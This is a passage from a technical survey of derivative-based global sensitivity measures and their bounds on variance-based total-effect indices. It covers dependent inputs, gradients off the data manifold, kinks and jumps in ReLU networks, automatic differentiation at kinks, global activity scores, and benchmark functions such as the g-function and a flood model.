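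| ν_i/V | 0.251 | 50 |

For the sum, the main-effect index is larger than the conditional total-effect index, which cannot happen with independent inputs. X_1 nearly determines X_2, so it predicts almost all of the output on its own but adds almost nothing once X_2 is known. An analyst who dropped both inputs because their conditional indices are 0.005 would lose all the information about the output.

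The two versions also suit different screening decisions. T_i^c is the smallest mean squared error with which any function of the other inputs can reproduce f, so an analyst can use it to judge whether a new model could omit input i. T_i^m applies when the analyst keeps the existing model and freezes the input. If the analyst draws the frozen value at random from the input's marginal distribution, the mean squared error averages 2·T_i^m. For x_1 + x_2, this error is half of V, even though the conditional index is tiny.

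### The conditional gradient bound

The mean squared gradient ν_i equals T_i^m in both columns of the table, but only because f is linear. In the example where f is flat until the inputs differ by 1, ν_1 is nearly zero but T_1^m is 0.28. ν_i cannot bound T_i^m in general because it averages gradients over the data, while T_i^m depends on the values of f far from the data.

The conditional version does have a gradient bound. Fix the other inputs at z and let C_i(z) be the Poincaré constant of the conditional distribution of X_i given X_−i = z. The one-dimensional inequality gives

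Var(f(X) | X_−i = z) ≤ C_i(z)·E[g_i² | X_−i = z],

and averaging over z gives

T_i^c ≤ E[C_i(X_−i)·g_i²].

If C_i(z) never exceeds some number K, then T_i^c ≤ K·ν_i. With independent inputs, C_i(z) is the same for every z, and the formula becomes the gradient upper bound.

When the inputs are jointly normal, the conditional distribution of X_i is also normal, and its variance s_i² does not depend on z. This is the variance left over after a linear regression of X_i on the other inputs. Applying the earlier two-sided bound to each conditional distribution and averaging gives

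s_i²·(E[g_i])² ≤ T_i^c ≤ s_i²·ν_i.

For f = x_1 − x_2, each ν_i is 1. With the marginal variance of 1 as the constant, the bound on the index is 1/0.02 = 50, which is useless. The conditional variance is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which gives a bound of 0.0199/0.02 = 0.995. This equals the exact conditional index because f is linear in each input.

Lamboni (2026) writes in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* that the derivative-based bounds fail for dependent inputs. For normal inputs, the bound on T_i^c still holds with the marginal constant but is loose, since s_i² never exceeds σ_i². With other distributions, the bound can fail. For example, let X_1 be uniform on [0, 3], and let X_2 be 0 if X_1 falls in the middle third and 1 otherwise. Let f = x_2·h(x_1), where h rises smoothly from 0 to 1 between 1 and 2 and is flat elsewhere. Given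 X_2 = 1, the distribution of X_1 has the same gap as in the earlier example, so ν_1 is zero although the conditional index of X_1 is 0.75. The marginal constant is 9/π², but the conditional constant is infinite.

### Slopes where the data hardly vary

The gradient in the difference example, (1, −1), points in a direction in which the data hardly vary. A slope in such a direction can dominate a saliency map but barely affect the output. With the same correlated inputs, the function (x_1 + x_2)/2 has a saliency of 0.5 for each input. Adding x_1 − x_2 changes the saliencies to 1.5 and −0.5, which suggests that the inputs have opposing effects, but it raises V only from 0.995 to 1.015. The added term accounts for 80 per cent of the squared gradient but only 2 per cent of the variance.

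If the data do not vary along a direction, they give no information about the slope in that direction. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) therefore uses a constraint that changes a model's gradients only in such directions, which leaves its predictions on natural data unaffected.

Training may also leave these slopes where they started. Melamed and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, training only the first layer's weights on data that lie in a flat subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of data points, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. If ℓ directions are perpendicular to the data and k units are active at a given data point, they prove that the gradient's perpendicular part there has a length of at least

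√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). With half the units active and three quarters of the directions unused, this is 0.43. The whole gradient of such a network before training has a length of about 0.7. Smaller initial weights, or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights, shrink the leftover slopes.

Real data seldom lie exactly in a flat subspace. Researchers more often assume that the data lie near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) warns that PCA can then misclassify directions that leave the manifold as directions along it.

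Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, avoided this problem by generating their own data. They trained a generative model on MNIST and used it to produce 1,024-pixel digits from only 10 underlying numbers, so they could compute the directions along the manifold at every image. For a classifier with over 99 per cent test accuracy, the fraction of the gradient's length in those directions was 0.31 on average, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Since ν_i uses squares, only about 10 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold.

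The fraction rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Even a classifier that makes no test errors can have a gradient perpendicular to the manifold at almost half of the points, as in a problem constructed by Bordt and colleagues.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the fraction to 0.68. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found a similar pattern in an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. With little or no regularisation of its slopes, random changes off the estimated manifold altered the output more than equally large changes along it. Stronger regularisation reduced the off-manifold response first, and accuracy fell steeply only once the on-manifold response fell too. They attribute this to a conflict between penalising slopes and fitting the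 labels, which arises along the manifold but not off it.

The raw mean squared gradient of a conventionally trained image classifier may therefore mostly measure responses to changes that do not occur in the data. These responses contribute nothing to V, although attackers can exploit them. The conditional constant removes these responses because it is close to zero for a pixel whose neighbours almost determine its value.

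### Dependency models

Another remedy is to rewrite the model in terms of independent variables, to which all the earlier bounds apply. Lamboni and Kucherenko (2021), in *Multivariate sensitivity analysis and derivative-based global sensitivity measures with dependent variables*, do this with a dependency model, which expresses some inputs as functions of another input and fresh independent noise. In the normal example,

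X_2 = 0.99·X_1 + 0.141·Z_2,

where Z_2 is standard normal and independent of X_1. Substituting this into x_1 − x_2 gives 0.01·X_1 − 0.141·Z_2. The gradient upper bounds are then 0.005 for X_1 and 0.995 for Z_2, and both are exact. By the chain rule, the slope along X_1 is now g_1 + 0.99·g_2, which includes the change in x_2 that usually accompanies a change in x_1.

The result depends on the order of the inputs. If X_2 comes first, the two indices swap. The last input's index is its conditional total-effect index, while the first input's index also includes everything it shares with the others. *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices* (Lamboni, 2021) shows how to build dependency models from a known joint distribution or estimate them from data, but d inputs have d! possible orders.

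Knowing which inputs cause others can narrow the choice. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) maps a network's inputs to independent noise variables and offers an average over only those orders in which causes precede their effects. It assumes a causal graph without loops or hidden common causes. This assumption may be reasonable for some tables of medical data, but pixels have no obvious causal order.

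Lamboni's 2026 paper instead averages symmetrically over the positions an input can take. For the correlated pair, this gives each input an index of 0.5, both in the sum and in the difference. The method needs up to 5,040 model runs per sampled point for ten mutually dependent inputs, and over 7 million for twenty. The paper also derives gradient bounds that need less computation, but they use the largest absolute slope anywhere, so one steep region can make them useless for a network. *Active subspace methods and derivative-based Shapley effects for functions with non-independent variables* (2026) extends active subspaces to dependent inputs. In its simulations, the derivative-based version did better on some functions and the variance-based version on others.

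### Bounds for groups of inputs

Bounding the effect of a whole group avoids the choice of order, and Heredia's block bounds do this for groups that are independent of one another. For a jointly normal group I with covariance matrix Σ, the bound on the group's total effect is

T_I ≤ E[∇_I fᵀ·Σ·∇_I f],

where ∇_I f contains the derivatives with respect to the group's inputs. The off-diagonal entries of Σ let slopes cancel when the inputs move together. For x_1 − x_2, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, exactly V. The ordinary multivariate Poincaré inequality replaces Σ with its largest eigenvalue, 1.99, and gives 3.98, which is 199 times too large.

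Heredia's main results concern Liouville distributions, a family of distributions for positive inputs that generalises the Dirichlet distribution. The Dirichlet distribution describes shares x_1, …, x_n that add up to 1, such as the proportions of ingredients in a mixture. If A is the sum of its parameters, the inequality he starts from is equivalent to

V ≤ (1/A)·E[Σ x_i·g_i² − (Σ x_i·g_i)²].

The expression in brackets is the variance of the slopes, weighted by the shares. It is zero when all the slopes are equal, so the bound correctly excludes the one direction in which the data cannot vary, an increase in every share at once.

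He also transfers such inequalities to inputs that have different marginal distributions but the same copula. A copula describes how inputs depend on each other, separately from their marginals. He tested the bounds on a flood model with eight inputs, six of them in three correlated pairs, using 80 sampled points per estimate. With normal copulas, the weighted bounds were tighter than the ordinary ones for every group. They were also close to the true indices, except for the effect of dyke height on cost. With Clayton copulas, which tie low values together more strongly than high ones, the bound for river flow and friction was also inaccurate. Some estimates were far too high because the weights grow very large near the bottom of an input's range.

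A group bound cannot rank the inputs within a group. The pixels in an image all depend on one another, so they form a single group, whose total-effect index is always 1.

### Principal-component coordinates

PCA offers a compromise for images by replacing correlated pixels with uncorrelated components. Hahn and colleagues add a layer in front of a trained network that turns components back into pixels, so the outputs stay the same while the inputs become components. If w_j is the direction of component j and λ_j is its variance, the gradient upper bound for normal data is

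λ_j·E[(w_jᵀ·∇f)²].

A slope in a direction without variance now adds nothing to the bound. In the correlated pair, the components are (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and (x_1 − x_2)/√2, with variances of 1.99 and 0.01. The function x_1 − x_2 has a mean squared slope of 2 along the second component, so that component's bound is 0.02, which again equals V exactly.

These indices describe components, each of which may spread over the whole image, and they do not convert back into indices for pixels. As Hahn and colleagues acknowledge, uncorrelated components may still be dependent unless the data are jointly normal. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have uncorrelated coordinates, but each coordinate determines the size of the other. The function x_1² + x_2² is constant on that circle, so V is zero, yet both mean squared gradients are 2. PCA can only rotate the circle, which leaves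 V and the mean squared gradients unchanged.

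## Models with kinks, jumps and steep transitions

The gradient upper bound, T_i ≤ C_i·ν_i, turns slopes back into changes of output, so it also needs f to be smooth enough for this to work. The exact condition is that integrating the derivative along x_i recovers f: for almost all values of the other inputs,

f(b) − f(a) = ∫_a^b g_i dx_i

whenever input i moves from a to b. The inputs in this section are independent.

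The gradient-based bound on the total-effect index can fail when a function is differentiable only almost everywhere. Roustant and colleagues give the Cantor function as a counterexample. On [0, 1] it equals 1/2 over the middle third, 1/4 and 3/4 over the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. It is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its flat pieces have total length 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. For a uniform input, its variance is 1/20 and its mean squared gradient is 0. The bound would therefore give a total-effect index of 0, but the true value is 1.

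The bound is uninformative for some functions that meet the condition. The square root of x is the integral of its slope, 1/(2√x), but the squared slope, 1/(4x), has an infinite average over [0, 1].

ReLU networks pass the test because they are Lipschitz, and every Lipschitz function is the integral of its derivative. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance its inputs move. Weighted sums and ReLUs are Lipschitz, and so is any finite chain of them. Maxima and absolute values also pass, since one can build them from ReLUs. For example, |x| equals ReLU(2x) − x.

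### The cost of a kink

Let f = ReLU(x), where x is a standard normal input. The variance V of f is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The slope is 1 on half of the draws and 0 on the rest, so the mean gradient and the mean squared gradient are both 0.5. For normal inputs, the sensitivity index lies between the squared mean gradient and the mean squared gradient, each divided by V. Here the bounds are 0.25/0.341 = 0.73 and 0.5/0.341 = 1.47, and the true index is 1 because x is the only input.

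The upper bound is 47 per cent too high for ReLU(x), which has a kink, and 100 per cent too high for x², which is smooth. The factor of overestimation is the average degree in the function's Hermite expansion, weighted by each degree's share of the variance. For ReLU(x), the linear term carries 73 per cent of the variance, and the share of degree k falls roughly as k^(−5/2), which is fast enough to keep the average degree at 1.47.

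The position of the kink matters more than its presence. For ReLU(x − 2), which is active on only 2.3 per cent of draws, the same bounds run from 0.09 to 4.0. A unit that rarely switches on affects the bounds much as strong curvature does.

### What software returns at a kink

Automatic differentiation, the method software uses to compute gradients, multiplies the derivatives of a program's elementary steps. At a kink the slope does not exist, so the software must assign it a value. According to Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, the popular libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all set the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, although any value between 0 and 1 is defensible. For |x| at 0, Baumgärtner and Bethke (2024), in *Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic Differentiation*, list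 a slope of 1 for JAX and 0 for PyTorch and TensorFlow.

These conventions can give wrong answers. The function

ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x

is zero for every x. At x = 0 both ReLUs contribute a slope of 0, the last term contributes 1, and the software returns 1. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, use a zero function of this kind to make the same point. The result depends on how someone wrote the program, as *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) stresses, and it need not even be a weighted average of the gradients nearby. One of Baumgärtner and Bethke's examples is

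|x_1| + |x_2 − x_1| − |1 − cos(x_1) − sin(x_2)|.

If each absolute value is assigned a slope of 1 at the origin, the computed gradient there is (0, 2). But if an average of nearby gradients has a first component of 0, its second component is at most 1.

The slope that software assigns at a kink seldom affects the mean squared gradient, because an input with a probability density almost never lands exactly on a kink. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) proves that automatic differentiation gives the correct gradient almost everywhere for a class that includes nearly all the functions in deep learning. In experiments with random weights, though, *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) found that hidden units can receive exactly 0, where their kinks are, with positive probability.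 If every unit in one layer is off and the next layer has no constant terms, all the units in that next layer receive 0 over a whole region of inputs. The gradient is still correct there, because the chain rule multiplies the arbitrary slope by the slope of a constant, which is zero.

Rounding makes exact zeros more common than the theory predicts. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and compared setting the derivative at the kink to 0 and to 1 over all of MNIST. The choice changed at least one gradient for all of the draws at 16-bit precision, 40 per cent at 32-bit and none at 64-bit. These were gradients with respect to the weights, and a single changed gradient anywhere in the data was enough for a draw to count, so the figures are little guide to the error in an average saliency. Black regions in images can affect saliency more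 directly. Each first-layer unit in a convolutional network receives only a small part of the image. If that part is entirely black, with pixel values of 0, and the unit has no constant term, the unit sits exactly on its kink, and the saliency of those pixels depends partly on the derivative chosen there.

### Jumps

Jumps are a far more serious problem for gradient-based saliency than kinks. Hard class labels, decision trees and quantised networks all have jumps. Decision trees are constant within each region of input space, and quantised networks round their internal numbers to a coarse grid. All three have a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

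If the input x is uniform on [−½, ½] and f is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, then f has variance 1/4. The total-effect index of x is 1 but ν is 0, so screening by gradients would discard the only input.

Finite differences fail in the opposite way, because the bound they give grows without limit as the step length h shrinks. The output changes over a step only if the jump lies between x and x + h, which has probability h. The squared ratio of output change to step length is then 1/h², so its average is 1/h. Using that average as ν gives a bound on the index of 41 for h = 0.01 and 405 for h = 0.001. The cosine expansion also gives an infinite bound, since the variance of the k-th cosine falls only as 1/k² while its weight grows as k². An infinite bound is useless, but it is still valid, unlike the zero that automatic differentiation returns.

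With a quantised model, a sensible step length avoids the problem. Suppose the model rounds x down to the nearest tenth. A step of 0.1 always changes the output by 0.1, so the mean squared ratio of output change to step length is 1, as it is for the unrounded function. A step of 0.01 gives 10 and a step of 0.001 gives 100, because steps much shorter than the grid spacing measure the effect of the rounding.

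For a hard label there is no need for slopes at all. If the output is 0 or 1, half the probability that a redraw of input i changes the label is exactly T_i. Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, use an equivalent formula,

T_i = E[p_i·(1 − p_i)],

where p_i is the probability of label 1 when the other inputs are fixed and only input i varies.

### Steep transitions

Classifiers usually output probabilities, which are continuous, but a confident classifier comes close to a jump. Consider the sigmoid

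f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)),

again with x uniform on [−½, ½]. Its slope is k·f·(1 − f), and so for large k

ν = ∫ k²f²(1 − f)² dx = k·∫₀¹ f(1 − f) df = k/6.

The variance is about 1/4 − 1/k, which hardly changes as k grows. The index is always 1, but the gradient upper bound on it is therefore 1.1 for k = 10, about 7 for k = 100 and about 68 for k = 1,000. Multiplying a classifier's logits by ten multiplies k by ten without changing any label, so the bound can become looser only because the classifier is more confident.

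The exact bound is far too high, but estimating it from a small sample often causes a worse error, because the estimate falls below the true index. At k = 1,000, the sigmoid rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within 0.44 per cent of the interval, and 94 per cent of ν comes from there. In about four out of ten samples of 100 points, too few points land near the transition to keep the estimated bound above the true index.

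Using Heredia and colleagues' method to build a weight from the sigmoid itself would make the bound exact, but only if the sigmoid's transition stays in one place. In a network, the other inputs normally move the transition.

### Transitions spread over many inputs

The steepness that loosens the bound is steepness along a single input, and a network can spread one transition over hundreds of them. Hoyt and Owen study this with ridge functions, which have the form

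f(x) = g(θ_1·x_1 + … + θ_d·x_d).

A single hidden unit is an example of a ridge function, which depends on the inputs only through a weighted sum. Here the inputs are standard normal and the squares of the weights θ_j add up to 1, so the weighted sum is standard normal too. The output variance V therefore does not depend on the number of inputs d, which makes it easy to see how the mean dimension, the sum of all total-effect indices, changes as d grows.

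Suppose first that g is Lipschitz, with slope at most L. Redrawing x_j shifts the weighted sum by θ_j times the change in x_j, and the mean square of that shift is 2θ_j². The redraw formula then gives T_j ≤ L²·θ_j². Summing over all inputs shows that the mean dimension is at most L²/V for any d. If g depends on r perpendicular weighted sums instead of one, the bound is r times as large.

For the ReLU, L is 1 and the limit is 2.93. The gradient upper bound does better, because it uses the average squared slope where the Lipschitz argument uses the largest. Here ν_j = θ_j²·E[g′²], so the mean dimension is at most

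E[g′²]/V = 0.5/0.341 = 1.47.

Hoyt and Owen's numerical value for about 134 million equally weighted inputs is also 1.47. The values agree because, when each of many inputs has a small weight, redrawing one of them changes the sum so little that the slope describes the whole change. Kinks therefore matter less as the number of inputs grows, provided that no single input dominates. With the same ReLU, the bound for each input is 47 per cent too high when there is one input, 11 per cent too high when there are ten equally weighted inputs, and 3 per cent too high when there are a hundred.

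Step functions behave quite differently. Let f be 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The total-effect index of input j is

T_j/V = (2/π)·arccos(1 − θ_j²),

which for small weights is close to 0.90·|θ_j|. With equal weights the mean dimension therefore grows as 0.90·√d. (Hoyt and Owen print 0.64·√d, through slips in evaluating an integral. For two equally weighted inputs the integral itself gives 4/3, which is correct, but their printed formula gives 1.) For 784 inputs the mean dimension of the step is about 25, compared with less than 1.5 for the ReLU of the same sum. For thresholds other than zero they prove that the mean dimension lies between two multiples of Σ|θ_j|, apart from a logarithmic factor in the upper one. If only r inputs have non-zero weights, and these are equal, the growth is roughly as √r.

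A small change in the weighted sum seldom carries it across the threshold, but when it does, the label changes by a full unit. The mean squared change in the label is therefore proportional to the size of the change in the sum, not to its square. If one small weight is ten times another, the total effects of their inputs differ by a factor of about 100 for a smooth function of the sum, but only about 10 for the label. An input that looks negligible for a smooth score may therefore still matter for the label.

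Mean dimension can grow at the same rate when g is steep but continuous. Hoyt and Owen's example is Φ(x_1 + … + x_d), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For large d, the sum is usually far from zero and the function is almost a step. Its mean dimension grows as 0.37·√d, and the gradient upper bounds add up to 0.45·√d. The bounds are only about 20 per cent higher because the function changes gradually along any one input, as Φ(x_j + constant). Gradient bounds therefore stay fairly tight for a steep transition if many inputs share it.

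Kinks can still make the gradient bound loose. Hoyt and Owen also consider ReLU(x_1 + … + x_d − (d − 1)) with inputs uniform on [0, 1], which is zero outside a corner of volume 1/d! in the cube. With ten inputs, each total-effect index is 0.77 and each gradient upper bound is 6.7. The bound grows roughly as d², although the index cannot exceed 1.

### Smoothing the model first

One remedy is to differentiate a smoother model. Averaging f over one of its inputs, say x_m, is what Hoyt and Owen call preintegration. It turns the step function above into

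Φ(Σ θ_j·x_j / θ_m), for all j ≠ m and positive θ_m,

which has derivatives of every order. If θ_m is ½, the gradient upper bound limits the mean dimension of this new function to 1.34, however many other inputs there are.

The averaging also deletes every ANOVA term that contains x_m. The total effects of the remaining inputs can therefore be too small, and a gradient bound on the averaged model is not a bound on the original. The missing part of T_j comes from the interactions between x_j and x_m and cannot exceed T_m, so adding T_m to the bound makes it valid for the original model. But T_m is large when x_m is important, which is also when preintegration smooths most.

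Adding noise to the inputs and averaging, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar drawback. Take the step at zero with one standard normal input, for which T is 0.25, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean squared gradient of the smoothed function is 0.21, which is already below T. To repair this, one can add back what the smoothing removed. If f_s is the average of f over noise in x_i alone, the triangle inequality gives

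√T_i ≤ √(C_i·E[(∂f_s/∂x_i)²]) + √(E[(f − f_s)²]).

For the step, this gives an upper bound on the index of 1.8 with noise of 0.5, and 5.3 with noise of 0.1. Both bounds are finite and valid, but still uninformative, because the index cannot exceed 1.

### Global active subspaces and activity scores

Another remedy is to replace the derivative with a ratio over a move of ordinary size. Yue and Ökten (2023), in *The Global Active Subspace Method*, redraw input i from its distribution and divide the change in output by the change in the input:

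D_i = (f(X′) − f(X)) / (X_i′ − X_i).

The matrix E[D·Dᵀ] then replaces the average gradient outer product, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which f changes most. In tests on the step function with 10 and 20 inputs and random weights, the leading eigenvector recovered the weights θ. Exact gradients cannot do this because they are all zero.

Yue and Ökten (2025), in *Global Activity Scores*, apply the formula for activity scores to the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this matrix and call the result the global activity score. With all d eigenvectors it is just the mean of D_i², written γ_i below. The bound on T_i takes two lines. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], then X_i and X_i′ are never more than 1 apart, so (f(X′) − f(X))² ≤ D_i². Averaging and halving both sides turns the left-hand side into the redraw formula:

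T_i ≤ γ_i/2.

With fewer eigenvectors, one has to add the next eigenvalue to the score, as with ordinary activity scores.

The proof is short because it uses a loose bound. Replacing the distance between two draws with its maximum loosens the bound by a factor of 6 when f is a straight line, whereas the gradient upper bound is only 1.22 times T_i in that case. The score becomes the better choice only when transitions are very steep, as the sigmoid example shows. The true index is 1 throughout this table.

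| Slope parameter k | Gradient upper bound | Bound from the global activity score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 676 | 30 |

The gradient bound grows in proportion to k, while the other bound grows only as log k. For an exact jump, even the score is infinite, because pairs of draws that lie close together on opposite sides of the jump contribute too much. Any finite estimate of the score therefore depends on how close together the sampled pairs are. Yue and Ökten's conditions exclude jumps by requiring bounded, continuous first derivatives. Kinks do not make the score infinite, because D_i can never exceed the Lipschitz constant.

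For standard normal inputs, Yue and Ökten prove that γ_i equals T_i whenever f is quadratic, whereas the mean squared gradient of x² is twice its T. γ_i is also much more accurate than the mean squared gradient for the rippled term from the first section, x_3 + 0.1·sin(50·x_3). The true value is 1.005, γ_i is 1.44 and the mean squared gradient is 13.5. But for normal inputs γ_i can also be too low, as with f = x³, where it is 9 and T is 15. Yue and Ökten's bound for unbounded inputs applies only if f is bounded. It multiplies γ_i by half the squared width of a box that contains most of the probability, and adds a term for the probability outside the box. A box from −3 to 3 gives a factor of 18.

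In Yue and Ökten's experiments, the scores followed total-effect indices more closely than gradients did when the output was noisy. But dividing by X_i′ − X_i makes the scores infinite at jumps and the constant loose, and without the division the diagonal of the matrix would be exactly 2T_i, as they point out. Their estimator of the scores takes 10d + 1 evaluations of f per sampled point, compared with d + 1 for the standard estimator of the total-effect indices, which requires only that f have finite variance. The division is useful for finding directions, but for measuring the importance of single inputs in a model with jumps, redrawing them without the division is simpler and exact.

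## Tests on functions and simulators with known indices

Analysts can calculate the total-effect indices of some simple functions exactly, and they can estimate those of a fast simulator closely by running it millions of times. Both methods give reliable values to compare with the gradient upper bound. These tests reveal little about how often important inputs are wrongly discarded, because the bound already prevents that error if the inputs are independent, the function is smooth enough and the gradient averages are accurate. They do show how many unimportant inputs the bound retains, whether it ranks the important ones correctly and how far it exceeds the indices. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss suggest ignoring an input if its index is below about 5 per cent, and the judgements on screening below use that threshold.

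### A product of V-shaped factors

Kucherenko and Iooss use a standard test case called the g-function,

f(x) = Π (|4x_i − 2| + a_i)/(1 + a_i),

with eight inputs uniform on [0, 1]. A larger a_i flattens the i-th factor and makes its input less important. For a = (0, 1, 4.5, 9, 99, 99, 99, 99), the first four total-effect indices are 0.79, 0.242, 0.034 and 0.011, and the other four are about 0.0001 each. The gradient upper bounds on the first four are 3.83, 1.18, 0.167 and 0.051. The order is right, but every bound is about 4.9 times too large, and the first two, being above 1, are uninformative.

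The factor of 4.9 comes from the V shape of |4x_i − 2|, which falls linearly from 2 to 0 and then rises linearly back to 2 as x_i goes from 0 to 1. Its variance is 1/3, the same as for a single straight line from 0 to 2, but it is twice as steep. Its mean squared slope is therefore four times as large, which raises the overestimate from 1.22 for the straight line to 4 × 1.22 = 4.9.

At the 5 per cent threshold, an analyst could discard inputs 3 to 8. The bound is below the threshold only for the last four, though for input 4 it is only 0.001 above. The weighted bound, which is exactly four times the index here, is 0.042 for input 4, so that input can be discarded too. The lower bounds of Kucherenko and Song add little information, since the larger of LB1 and LB2 is 0.17 for the first input.

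The correct ranking is less impressive than it looks. If f is a product of factors h_i(x_i), both T_i and ν_i contain the same averages of the other factors, which cancel in the ratio:

ν_i/T_i = E[h_i′²]/Var(h_i).

All eight factors of the g-function have the same shape, so this ratio is the same for every input and the bound cannot misrank them. Kucherenko and Iooss name product functions as a case where gradients can give the same ranking as total-effect indices, but this is guaranteed only if the factors have similar shapes. Take

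f(x) = (1 + cos(πx_1))·(1 + 0.2·cos(10πx_2)).

The indices are 0.96 and 0.057, while the gradient upper bounds are 0.96 and 5.7.

### Functions that treat their inputs differently

The 20-input function that Lamboni and colleagues adapted from Morris is a harder test, because its inputs have different distributions and it transforms some of them nonlinearly. Ten inputs hardly matter, with indices of at most 0.004 and bounds of at most 0.014. Of the other ten, only one has an index below 0.05, and its index and bound are both 0.029. Discarding inputs with bounds below 0.05 therefore removes the same eleven inputs as applying that cutoff to the indices.

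The bound is much worse at ranking inputs. For the five uniform inputs that enter linearly, it is about 1.2 times the index, as expected for a linear relationship. But an exponential input with an index of 0.165 has a bound of 7.98, and a Weibull input with an index of 0.055 has a bound of 1.53. The Weibull input is the ninth most important but ranks second by its bound.

Lamboni and colleagues suspect both the curve and the distributions, and find the distributions the more convincing explanation because exponential and Weibull inputs can take large values. The curve seems to matter more. Both inputs enter through 2.2·x/(x + 0.1) − 1, whose slope is 22 at x = 0 but only 0.2 at x = 1, so the steepest slopes occur at small values and not in the tail. Another input enters through the same curve but is uniform on [0, 1], and its bound is also nearly ten times too large. (The paper prints the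 denominator as x + 1, but its results fit x + 0.1.)

Kucherenko and Song also tested the Hartmann function, a sum of four bell-shaped wells in six uniform inputs. Interactions account for about two thirds of its variance. The least important input, with an index of 0.052, correctly has the smallest bound, 0.196. But the most important input, with an index of 0.482, has only the fourth-largest bound, and the second most important, at 0.398, has the fifth-largest. The bound is 1.4 to 3.8 times the index, depending on the input, while the five larger indices differ by a factor of at most 1.6. The bound therefore can't reliably rank inputs of similar importance.

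### The fifth-power term

Sobol′ and Kucherenko's warning example has mean squared gradients of 1.22 and 3.26 for two inputs that both have an index of 0.289. The difference comes entirely from its last term. Writing s_i for x_i − ½, that term is 50·s_1·s_2⁵, and its variance is

2,500·E[s_1²]·E[s_2¹⁰] = 0.0185.

This is an interaction, so it counts in full towards both T_1 and T_2, and the two inputs tie. Its slopes, however, are quite different:

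- along x_1, the slope is 50·s_2⁵, with a mean square of 0.22;
- along x_2, the slope is 250·s_1·s_2⁴, with a mean square of 2.26.

The linear terms add 1 to each, giving 1.22 and 3.26. The interaction accounts for only 5 per cent of the output's variance but 69 per cent of ν_2.

For an odd power s^m on this interval, the mean squared slope is 4m²(2m + 1)/(2m − 1) times the variance, which gives a factor of 12 for a straight line and 122 for a fifth power. The fifth power is steepest near the ends of the interval, so the outer fifth of the range (a tenth at each end) accounts for 87 per cent of the interaction's contribution to ν_2.

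Multiplying by the Poincaré constant and dividing by V gives bounds of 0.35, 0.94, 0.29 and 0.29 for the four inputs. No input falls below the threshold, so screening is correct. The order isn't strictly wrong either, because the first two inputs matter slightly more than the others, but the size of the second bound is badly misleading. A small change, raising the coefficient of the x_3 term from 1 to 1.5, makes the order wrong. T_3 rises to 0.188, compared with 0.102 for T_2, but ν_3 is only 2.25, so the mean squared gradient still ranks x_2 above x_3, which matters almost twice as much.

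Yue and Ökten tested their global activity scores, which use larger changes in the inputs instead of derivatives, on the original function. The scores still rank x_2 above x_1, but by a smaller margin. With all four eigenvectors, the exact scores are 1.58 for x_2 and 1.22 for x_1.

### Two river models

The flood model, a common test case in this literature, is a simplified hydraulic formula with eight independent inputs. It computes by how many metres a river overflows its dyke:

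S = Z_v + H − H_d − C_b, with H = (Q/(B·K_s·√((Z_m − Z_v)/L)))^0.6.

Here Q is the river's flow, K_s a friction coefficient, Z_v and Z_m the downstream and upstream riverbed levels, H_d the dyke's height, C_b the level of the bank, and L and B the river's length and width. The table combines the mean squared gradients from Lamboni and colleagues with the constants from Roustant, Barthe and Iooss. The older constants come from the median-density formula, 1/ρ(m)², except for the uniformly distributed dyke height, whose exact constant was already known. The table omits L and B because their indices are practically zero.

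| Input | Total-effect index | ν_i/V | Bound, older constants | Bound, exact constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 0.353 | 0.0000013 | 2.81 | 0.51 |
| Dyke height | 0.276 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Downstream level | 0.186 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.194 |
| Friction | 0.139 | 0.0033 | 1.24 | 0.188 |
| Bank level | 0.036 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.036 |
| Upstream level | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.004 |

(Lamboni and colleagues print half of these older bounds for the three levels, which have triangular distributions.)

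The raw mean squared gradients rank river flow, the most important input, seventh out of eight, because its unit, a cubic metre per second, is tiny compared with its range. The older constants rank it first but reverse the order of the next three inputs. The exact constants give the right order throughout, although downstream level is only narrowly above friction. They also bring the bank level below the 5 per cent threshold. All three columns use the same gradients, so the improvement comes entirely from the constants.

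The flood model has a second output, the cost of the dyke and of any flooding, for which Lamboni and colleagues also give gradients. Even with exact constants, the bound for dyke height is 0.62, the largest of all, but its index is 0.18, only the fourth largest. The effect of dyke height on cost is roughly V-shaped because a higher dyke reduces one part of the cost, but above 8 metres it also becomes more expensive to build. As in the g-function, the output falls and then rises again, which doubles its total change without a matching increase in variance. The weighted bounds of Heredia and colleagues were close to the true indices for the other inputs but not for dyke height.

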